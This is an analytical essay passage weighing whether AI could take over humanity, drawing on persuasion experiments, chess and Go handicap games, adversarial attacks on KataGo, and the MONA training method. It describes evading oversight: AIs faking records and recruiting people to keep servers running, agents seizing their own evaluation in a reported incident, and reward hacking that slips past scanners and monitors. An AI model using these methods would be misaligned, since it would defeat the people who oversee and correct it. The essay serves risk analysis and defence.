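The evidence on persuasion is more striking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June and later revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

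The table gives the average change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

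For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

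So the AI won with a familiar method, giving people a lot of information faster than anyone could type, rather than with anything like move 37. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulating people. But it does not count against their main point about aided humans, since a campaigner who used an AI to draft messages would presumably gain much of the same speed.

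In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The experiment tests behaviour as well as opinion, but it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already objected to an earlier study, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity willingly. Persuading a guard to hand over a password would be much harder.

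Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI whose plan depended on people staying persuaded would therefore have to keep talking to them, which would give others more chances to notice and reply.

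Neither the tournaments nor these experiments measure strategy over several years against opponents. The forecasters predicted events without trying to cause them, and nobody argued against the persuaders in the conversations. Barak and Edelman's two companies would make a better test if investors funded pairs of small firms equally, with an AI running one firm in each pair and people with AI advisers running the other. If the AI-run firms pulled further ahead each year, that would support the planning premise, although their competitors would be trying to outsell them, not to switch them off.

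## Whether people can hold out against moves they cannot predict

The defence premise, that people cannot guard against a plan they cannot anticipate, is false in chess when a player starts with enough extra pieces, because extra pieces help against almost any plan. People might also survive because the AI blunders, or because they have blocked many plans at once without working out each one. Players and researchers have tested all three possibilities on a small scale, mostly in games.

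### Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player can make a game against a weak one fairer by starting without some pieces, which is called giving odds. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes games in which its writer, rated about 1,100 internationally, received odds from Stockfish 14. The table uses the standard piece values, in which a knight or bishop is worth 3 points and a full side is worth 39.

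| Stockfish started without | Points for the player and for Stockfish | Results | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 39 and 36 | A few games, all lost | Not estimated |
| A rook | 39 and 34 | One win in about 50 games | 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 39 and 33 | Two wins, two losses | 3,549 |
| A queen | 39 and 30 | One loss in ten games | 3,900 |

The equivalent rating is roughly what someone would need to get the same results against Stockfish from the normal starting position. By this measure, the missing queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to the player. The samples are very small. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true chance of winning between 7 and 93 per cent. But the results at queen odds leave little doubt that extra material can make up for a very large difference in skill.

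The player's method was to keep every piece defended, check for simple traps and exchange pieces whenever possible, which didn't require working out what Stockfish was planning. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the material count goes from 39–30 to 27–18, so the player's lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left for setting traps.

An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although the difference is only one point of material. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game. By then the player, who had in effect been facing Stockfish on equal terms, had lost most of the lead.

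Using an advantage also takes skill. The essay quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a club player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

The chess engine Stockfish is a poor test of what skill can achieve from a losing position, because it chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it gives little preference to a trap that an amateur would probably fall into. Strong human players who give odds avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes.

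The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from self-play as AlphaZero did, have since built versions for odds games. One of them, LeelaQueenOdds, trained against a model of strong human players, so its search allows for the mistakes people make. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a person would need a rating on the chess site Lichess of 2,550 to break even with these versions at queen odds, 3,050 at rook odds and 3,200 at knight odds. His estimates were for fast games, with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. Magnus Carlsen's Lichess rating was 3,131.

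The player who had beaten Stockfish so easily at queen odds had a fast-game rating of 1,200 on the same site, 1,350 points below the break-even level. The Elo formula gives such a player about one chance in 2,400. This comparison is rough, because Kaufman's figures are one expert's estimates, a slower game would help the human, and the formula is unreliable for such large gaps. Still, under the same rules and with the same pieces, an extra queen was no longer enough for an amateur once the engine had learned to exploit human error, but Kaufman still expected a typical international master to come out ahead.

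An AI trained on human writing would have a lot of evidence about the mistakes people commonly make, but much less about the mistakes they make when resisting a takeover. It might therefore not exploit those mistakes as efficiently as Leela exploits human mistakes in chess.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The stones were worth about 18 points, and at the start the broadcast's computer analysis gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning. That figure reflects how a program, rather than a person, would do from the position. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many Go experts would have counted even a single win by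 Shin as a success, and some analysts had suggested that he might need six stones.

Shin planned to protect his lead by avoiding fights. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10 per cent if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70 per cent if he could reach the endgame.

KataGo won the first game when Shin resigned after 245 moves. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he felt that he never got to play the game he wanted. If Shin was right, the move was slightly unsound, unlike Move 37, but still helped KataGo because he had not prepared for it.

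Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. He steered it into a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves and played his part without error, which settled about a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says this left less room for complications. Shin did not have to guess what KataGo would otherwise have played there. He later started a fight in the centre despite his plan, and his estimated chance of winning fell to 89 per cent at one point, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

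In the third game KataGo played a different opening, but Shin concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent.

Three games are not much evidence, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. KataGo has also had limited practice at catching up against weaker players, since only a small part of its training uses games that start with handicap stones or give one side up to eight times as much search. Shin remarked that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind. A version trained to exploit human mistakes, as LeelaQueenOdds was, would probably have been harder to beat.

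Even so, the match clearly shows a person holding a lead against moves he could not predict. But Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and the match continued after it surprised him in the first game. People facing a takeover attempt might not get another chance after the first surprise.

### What the extra pieces stand for

In a conflict with an AI, the equivalent of chess material would include weapons, money, electricity, computers, legal authority and people willing to help. Humanity starts with nearly all of it. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* considers a fight between the world's armed forces and an AI that people have detected early, while it still depends on them for power and servers. The essay's writer doubts that the AI's intelligence could save it from a missile heading for its server farm.

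The essay leaves open how large a lead people would need to hold out. It would have to be far more than 30 per cent, because generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. In the real world, secrets, new technology and betrayal also favour the more intelligent side.

One reader objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that detecting its deceit would itself be a contest of intelligence. This is a serious problem for the comparison with chess, because both chess players know that they are playing, while an army is little use against an opponent that nobody has noticed.

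Chess pieces never change sides, but an AI could gain resources and supporters by stealing money, renting servers, and hiring or persuading people. It also wouldn't have to take turns, so it could act many times before people responded. Factories and armies still take time to build, which would limit this advantage where physical force mattered.

People could do the equivalent of exchanging pieces by shutting down data centres or cutting network connections, which would hurt them too but might hurt an AI running on those computers more. They would be less willing to do this if more of their economy ran on the same machines. If companies, power grids and armies come to rely on AI for daily operations, people will still own the equipment but be unable to switch it off without serious harm to themselves. The gradual delegation that worries Harari would therefore weaken their position even if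 no AI had yet tried to take anything.

People, however, could use AI systems that they still controlled. The essay suggests that a less intelligent but cooperative AI, backed by humanity's resources, might defeat a more intelligent one acting alone. The handicap games show that such an outcome is possible, but they can't show how much of an advantage in resources would offset a given gap in intelligence outside a game.

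### Lee's win in game 4

Lee had already lost the match when he won game 4 on 13 March 2016. At move 78, playing White, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo assigned the move the same 1-in-10,000 probability as move 37, so it may have searched the move too little to have a good answer ready.

Hassabis reported during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent then, and the estimate did not collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

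After this defeat, Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". A program can be much stronger overall than people and still make serious mistakes in particular positions.

This gives people some hope against an opponent whose plans they cannot follow, because the opponent may ruin those plans itself. That isn't much to rely on, though, since Lee won only one of the five games, and the only consequence of his three earlier defeats was that he lost the match.

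### Finding KataGo's blind spots

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched systematically for such flaws by training a program to attack a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat KataGo specifically, without having to become good at Go.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

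They trained another attacker, which found a more serious flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. Human amateurs can beat this attacker easily, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

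A person could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran on a public server, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would beat almost any opponent, human or machine.

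In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which it was about to fall into the trap. The original attacker's win rate against the new versions dropped, reaching zero in a test of 50 games. After more training, however, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against one of these versions at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second was to train the attacker and KataGo against each other in turn for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind caused the weakness. The table gives results for attackers trained to beat each version, including one figure from *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's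 website.

| Program | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on more of them, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

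The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but none removed the weakness. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired version usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, then lost to a slight variation of the same attack. People can see that these variations are all the same trap. KataGo apparently learned to avoid particular examples without learning what they had in common.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move but did worse when KataGo searched more. Pelrine succeeded in copying it only when KataGo did almost no searching. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new ring attacks but succeeded with another on the third try, even at 4,096 simulations.

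### Free trials against a frozen opponent

The attackers found these flaws under conditions that anyone defending against an AI would want. They could play as many games as they needed against a program that never changed, and could check how its network evaluated any position. An AI attempting a takeover would presumably not allow this, and a failed trial against it could do real harm.

However, people might have some of the same conditions before a takeover attempt. A company that develops an AI can freeze a copy of it and test it as often as its resources allow. It can also inspect the network's weights, which Wang and colleagues did not let their attackers do. But a takeover attempt, unlike a Go position, is hard to recreate realistically. A flaw found in the frozen copy might also disappear from the AI if it kept learning, and Tseng and colleagues suggest such updating as a way to protect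 Go programs.

A flaw found in one system can also exist in others that nobody has practised against. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies. Pelrine also used the trick successfully against Leela Zero.

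Before his match, Shin said that people could lure Go programs into mistakes in AlphaGo's day but now had to rely on skill. This may be true of ordinary play, but the attacks show that a luring strategy still worked on KataGo in 2024. Before the attacks, KataGo's many users had apparently not discovered this strategy in three years of playing and studying with the program.

The same experiments can also support the defence premise. KataGo was the stronger player, but as the defender it lost to an attack it had not met before, while its estimates showed almost no danger. Blocking the attacks it knew about did not protect it from new ones. An AI might likewise practise against copies of people's security software, which also changes slowly. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, but an attacker needs only one working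 attack.

### Defences that don't depend on guessing the plan

A lock keeps out burglars whose plans its owner never guessed, because many burglars need to get through the door, whatever they want and whenever they come.

Suppose that an AI has 1,000 workable plans for a takeover and that people can guess 100 of them. If they block each of those separately, 900 remain. But suppose 990 of the plans require the AI to copy itself to computers outside the company that runs it. A reliable barrier against such copying would block all 990, most of which nobody had thought of. The numbers are invented, and the ten remaining plans would still matter, but blocking a step that many plans share can stop far more of them than guessing plans one at a time.

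The simplest defence against an AI's unpredictable moves is to limit what it can do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of software that manages a data centre's workload. Engineers can define a safe range of settings and let the software choose freely within it. They can also stop an AI that uses a computer from permanently deleting files.

Farquhar and colleagues call such limits sensible but doubt that they will be enough for general-purpose AI. To set them, people have to know which actions are dangerous, and in the real world there are usually many ways to get the same result. An AI that can't delete a file might overwrite it with blanks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, exchanged messages through a service meant for installing software. Limits also make an AI less useful, since one that can't send a message can't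 do much office work.

Formal verification offers stronger assurance than testing a program on examples. Programmers write down exactly what the program must never do and prove that no possible input will make it do so, which means they do not have to imagine any particular attack. For a tic-tac-toe program, a computer can check all 5,478 positions that can arise and confirm that the program never loses from a position it could have drawn. Larger programs need a general proof, which a checker like Lean's kernel can verify.

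But the proof covers only what is in the description it starts from. It might establish that an AI's software can't send data over the network if the hardware works as specified. It would not rule out the AI persuading an employee to carry the data out. People would also have to define "takeover" precisely enough to prove that an AI could not cause one, which is much harder than defining a lost game.

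### Training an AI on what its overseer endorses

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which changes what an AI learns to do rather than blocking its actions. They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, particularly when the hack takes several steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to a high total reward, including rewards that come much later. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step, the system learns to choose the action at step *t* that maximises the expected value of

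*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

Training can therefore reinforce an odd early step because of a benefit fifty steps later, even if nobody understands the connection. With MONA, the system learns to maximise only

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

*A*ₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer in advance.

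An example from the paper shows why this might work against plans nobody has anticipated. Suppose a company trains an AI to make money, and the AI discovers it can do this by emailing people malicious software. The company adds a scanner to catch the malicious code. Ordinary training may then teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because this leads to more money later. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees some reason to prefer it, so the overseer does not need to have thought of the trick.

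Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three simple settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on a better set of tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it earned a lower reward during training but wrote better code.

In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and the monitor did not detect this.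 With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect how well the model's decisions scored.

In the remaining setting, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both in and collect two rewards, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

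These settings have only two steps or a very small world, and the researchers built them to make hacking possible. They show that the method can work as intended, but not that it would work for an AI capable of a takeover. The method can also fail easily. In the loan task, the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, because the copy responded to those signals. Approval has to come from a judgement about the step itself, without evidence of what the step achieved.

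Good approval is also hard to provide. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the box-pushing task with one that had learned from examples. The best version showed no hacking, but mainly because the agent rarely accomplished anything. It did what the researchers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. Longer training might close much of the gap, since Heath used a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

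Even with a good overseer, an AI trained with MONA will not learn surprising but excellent strategies. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. An overseer in 2016 would have disapproved of a fifth-line shoulder hit, and AlphaGo would not have learned from the wins that followed. The researchers argue that such strategies were safe to allow in Go because the reward was exactly what people wanted. When the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy might be brilliant or might be exploiting the error, and people may not be able to tell which.

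The loss would be only partial, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. An AI could still outperform its overseer by finding steps that the overseer recognises as good. Overseers can also learn, and a professional who has studied with KataGo for years might approve of move 37 today. But Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because they considered those systems' mistakes limited enough for people to detect and correct.

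MONA can't stop an AI from doing serious harm in a single step that the overseer wrongly approves, so the steps must be small enough to judge. It also removes only the incentive that comes from this part of training. An AI could still try to take over if it had acquired that goal in some other way.

### Routes that nobody knows of

Strong uncontainability is the most serious problem for all of these defences, because people can deliberately block only the routes they know about. Bird and Layzell had not thought of radio signals, so a proof based on their understanding of how their evolved circuit worked would not have covered them. An overseer who would not recognise a dangerous strategy even after seeing it might approve every step of it.

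Defences can still help against a strategy nobody predicted. Any strategy has to begin with something the AI can do, so an AI with fewer connections, permissions and instruments has fewer ways to start. The strategy also has to end with effects that matter to people. Guards can put an alarm on a safe without knowing about a tunnel, and people could watch for unexplained use of electricity, money or computing power without knowing what it was for. An AI could try to hide these signs, but its plan would then have to defeat the monitoring as well as the other defences.

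Such measures work against many unforeseen plans, so the defence premise is false as a general rule. It may still be true of an AI so much more capable than people that it could find a way around every barrier and alarm they had built. The games cannot show how likely that is, because their rules define every possible move in advance.

Much would also depend on how quickly an unforeseen plan did irreversible damage. If someone forged a country's banknotes on a huge scale, the government could issue new ones, because it would still control the currency. Shin's month of preparation failed at KataGo's second move, but he changed his opening two days later. People could recover in the same way only if the AI's first success left them able to respond.

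## Whether the takeover argument needs unforeseeable strategies

An AI might not need an unforeseen plan to take over. Armies have often beaten opponents who knew what was coming, because they had more soldiers or moved faster. Similarly, some writers on AI risk describe a takeover by methods that people already use against each other. These writers need a reason other than surprise to think that people would fail to stop it.

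### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even without unforeseeable strategies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence that makes better plans than people could imagine. He then sets it aside and supposes instead that AIs can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer.

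In Karnofsky's version, the danger comes from the number of AI copies that could run at once. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could find cheaper ways to run themselves and earn money to rent more computers, so he thinks there could soon be billions.

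The estimate is very sensitive to the ratio between the two amounts of computing. If a copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be 3 million copies, which would be a large workforce but too few to rival humanity.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would first acquire property where nobody could shut them down. They might use money, threats or promises to recruit people to rent servers in their own names. Or they might fake the records of the company running them, so they seemed to be doing their assigned work. From there they could develop weapons and break into other people's machines.

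Criminals already use front companies and false records. A takeover plan that relied on these methods would be secret without being unforeseeable. Investigators would at least know what to look for, even if they didn't know when the plan would be carried out.

Karnofsky assumes coordination rather than surprise. He asks readers to suppose that AIs consistently work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to later posts. If most of the AIs that people were using for defence joined in, people would lose the help that Barak and Edelman expect them to have. Spreading AIs across many companies and governments would not help either, since those AIs would not be balancing each other. But if only a tenth of the 300 million copies joined, people would still have 270 million to help find and resist them.

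Critics dispute this assumption. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker, who calls AI a multiplayer game. Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he thinks this will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. This objection works better against a scenario in which a single AI acts alone than against Karnofsky's, in which owners keep paying because the AIs seem to be making them money.

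In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked together and some refused, which is a little evidence about coordination. But they all came from OpenAI and were taking the same test, so this is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin introduces them. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

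He lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as the means. Only the weapons would have to be new. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his account of how an AI might resist a government that tried to shut it down. It could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also leave ordinary people unsure whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing AI. People in this scenario might know exactly what methods the AI was using and still fail to stop it because they could not agree to act.

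Unlike Karnofsky, who relies on large numbers of roughly human-level workers, Christiano relies on AI's superior ability. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He bases this on progress since 2018 and on the prospect of AI automating AI research. He thinks AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. He says machine learning could see something similar, although it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

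If such systems existed, familiar methods might well be enough. But "everything" includes directing a campaign against governments for months or years, the ability for which there is least evidence. Granting Christiano's assumption about ability therefore means granting most of the planning premise.

Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence would have a well over 30 per cent chance of taking over before the year ended. That chance would have to account for the AI's goals, its plans and people's defences. Christiano doesn't claim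 to have calculated it, and he said that there is no quantitative model or reference class for a takeover, so any number expresses a subjective opinion.

Christiano also compares the Hugging Face incident with a takeover attempt. In Wiblin's summary, it followed almost the same course, because the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on the Daily Mail's, lists the steps that Christiano thinks a more capable system might add: taking control of one company, spreading across the internet, taking over other organisations and recruiting people.

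The incident is good evidence for the early steps. But to take over, the agents would also have to keep control after people noticed, and Hugging Face contained the attack. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects many people do not believe such an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it. He finds it plausible, because an AI that has tampered with its own grading has a reason to stop people from undoing the change. But he also writes that it could end better if the AI got its high score and did not care about controlling anything else, if it decided the risk was too great, or if people noticed in time.

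### An engine that misjudges some positions

The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could take over while failing at some tasks that people find easy. It responds to people who cite such failures as evidence that AI could not take over. Its examples are chess positions that Stockfish misjudges. In one of them, White has extra pieces but can't break through Black's defences, an arrangement that chess players call a fortress. A beginner can see that Black will survive by moving the king back and forth, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where 50 moves without progress make the game a draw. Despite such errors, Stockfish is rated about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has achieved.

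Commenters reply that such positions are rare and that programmers could probably fix the problem. Stockfish's developers test every change in games between versions of the program, and detecting fortresses has not improved its play enough to justify the complexity. The author thinks the flaw is more fundamental, since people can also solve some composed problems hundreds of moves long that the engine cannot.

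The flaw does Stockfish little harm because fortresses are rare. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones also rarely came up in ordinary play, but it did serious harm once opponents learned to steer games towards it. So the post is right that an AI does not have to be best at everything, but the AI does have to avoid weaknesses that its opponents can exploit. The post assumes that an AI's remaining weaknesses would matter as little in a struggle for control as fortresses do in chess. That seems reasonable if the AI is bad at visual puzzles, but much less so if it is bad at noticing that a long plan rests on a mistake.

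### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could permanently lose influence without any AI having a secret plan or even seeking power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people's participation. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for workers, officials and artists, that need disappears. Companies that replace people grow richer and can spend their money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position through politics.

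The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is close to Harari's worry about delegation. It counts as a takeover only in a loose sense, because nobody needs to intend the result. Their argument assumes that competition would be too strong for people to resist even if they saw what was happening, so it doesn't depend on surprise and Move 37 has no bearing on whether it is right. A critic could reply that people have often restricted profitable practices, such as child labour, and that they would have years to do so here.

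### How much surprise adds

A simple formula separates the part of the case that rests on surprise. Suppose that an AI tries to take over. Let *n* be the chance that it would succeed by methods people can already describe. Let *u* be the chance that it would succeed by some other method if those were not enough. Its total chance of success is

*n* + (1 − *n*)*u*

| Chance by known methods (*n*) | Total if *u* = 0% | Total if *u* = 50% | Total if *u* = 90% |
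|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 96% |

Someone persuaded by Karnofsky or Christiano to put *n* at 60 per cent already expects the AI to win, and allowing for unforeseeable strategies raises that estimate only moderately. Someone who puts *n* at 10 per cent could reach an overall estimate anywhere between 10 and 91 per cent, depending almost entirely on *u*. But *u* is much harder to investigate, because researchers can test how well AI hacks or persuades but not a method that nobody has described.

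### The charge that the argument cannot be tested

Critics therefore object that an appeal to unknown plans can support whatever conclusion its author prefers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three have a stake in the question, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They mainly criticize the theory that AIs trained by current methods will have alien motives. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones.

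Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests and cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human. They also object to the claim that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives because its makers trained it to seem friendly. If a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, nobody seriously suspects a plot to poison everyone, rather than generosity, without specific evidence.

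The cookie argument applies to hidden plans as well as hidden motives. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win, so their good behaviour looks the same as a harmless AI's. Describing an AI's methods therefore doesn't make it easy to test whether it intends to use them. The comparison with a colleague is less convincing, though. We know a lot about why people bring food to work, and that they extremely rarely poison it, but we have no such record for systems much more capable than us.

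A claim that is hard to test may still be true, and its denial may be just as hard to test. Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He expects events far more shocking than the Hugging Face incident, yet says he would still rule out the death of all humans. It seems that nothing he could observe before the disaster itself would change his mind. An untested claim doesn't justify great confidence on either side, whether the probability given is 99 per cent or zero.

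Barnett and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They argue that AIs will pass through intermediate stages in which they can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over. Microsoft is in a similar position today, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily conquer the world. People could find and correct problems during those stages. The stages would also help against unforeseen strategies, because some would appear while the damage was still limited. They would help less if AIs held back their best strategies until they could win, or if the stages lasted only a few months, as Christiano fears.

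Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident, which happened eight months after the essay. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to fool their scorer. But Barnett and colleagues consider reward hacking very far from a catastrophe, while Christiano thinks the same failure in a much more capable system could lead to one.

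### The novice who has seen the engine win

Defenders of the takeover argument reply that a novice playing the chess engine Stockfish should expect to lose, even if the novice can't name the winning moves. This comparison shows that a prediction of defeat can be useful without including the plan. But the novice has seen the engine win, or can at least look up its results.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses a calculation from 1662 to criticise numerical estimates of AI doom. The London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. A chess rating can be checked in the same way, but Christiano's coin-flip estimate of the risk if developers built AI as fast as they could cannot.

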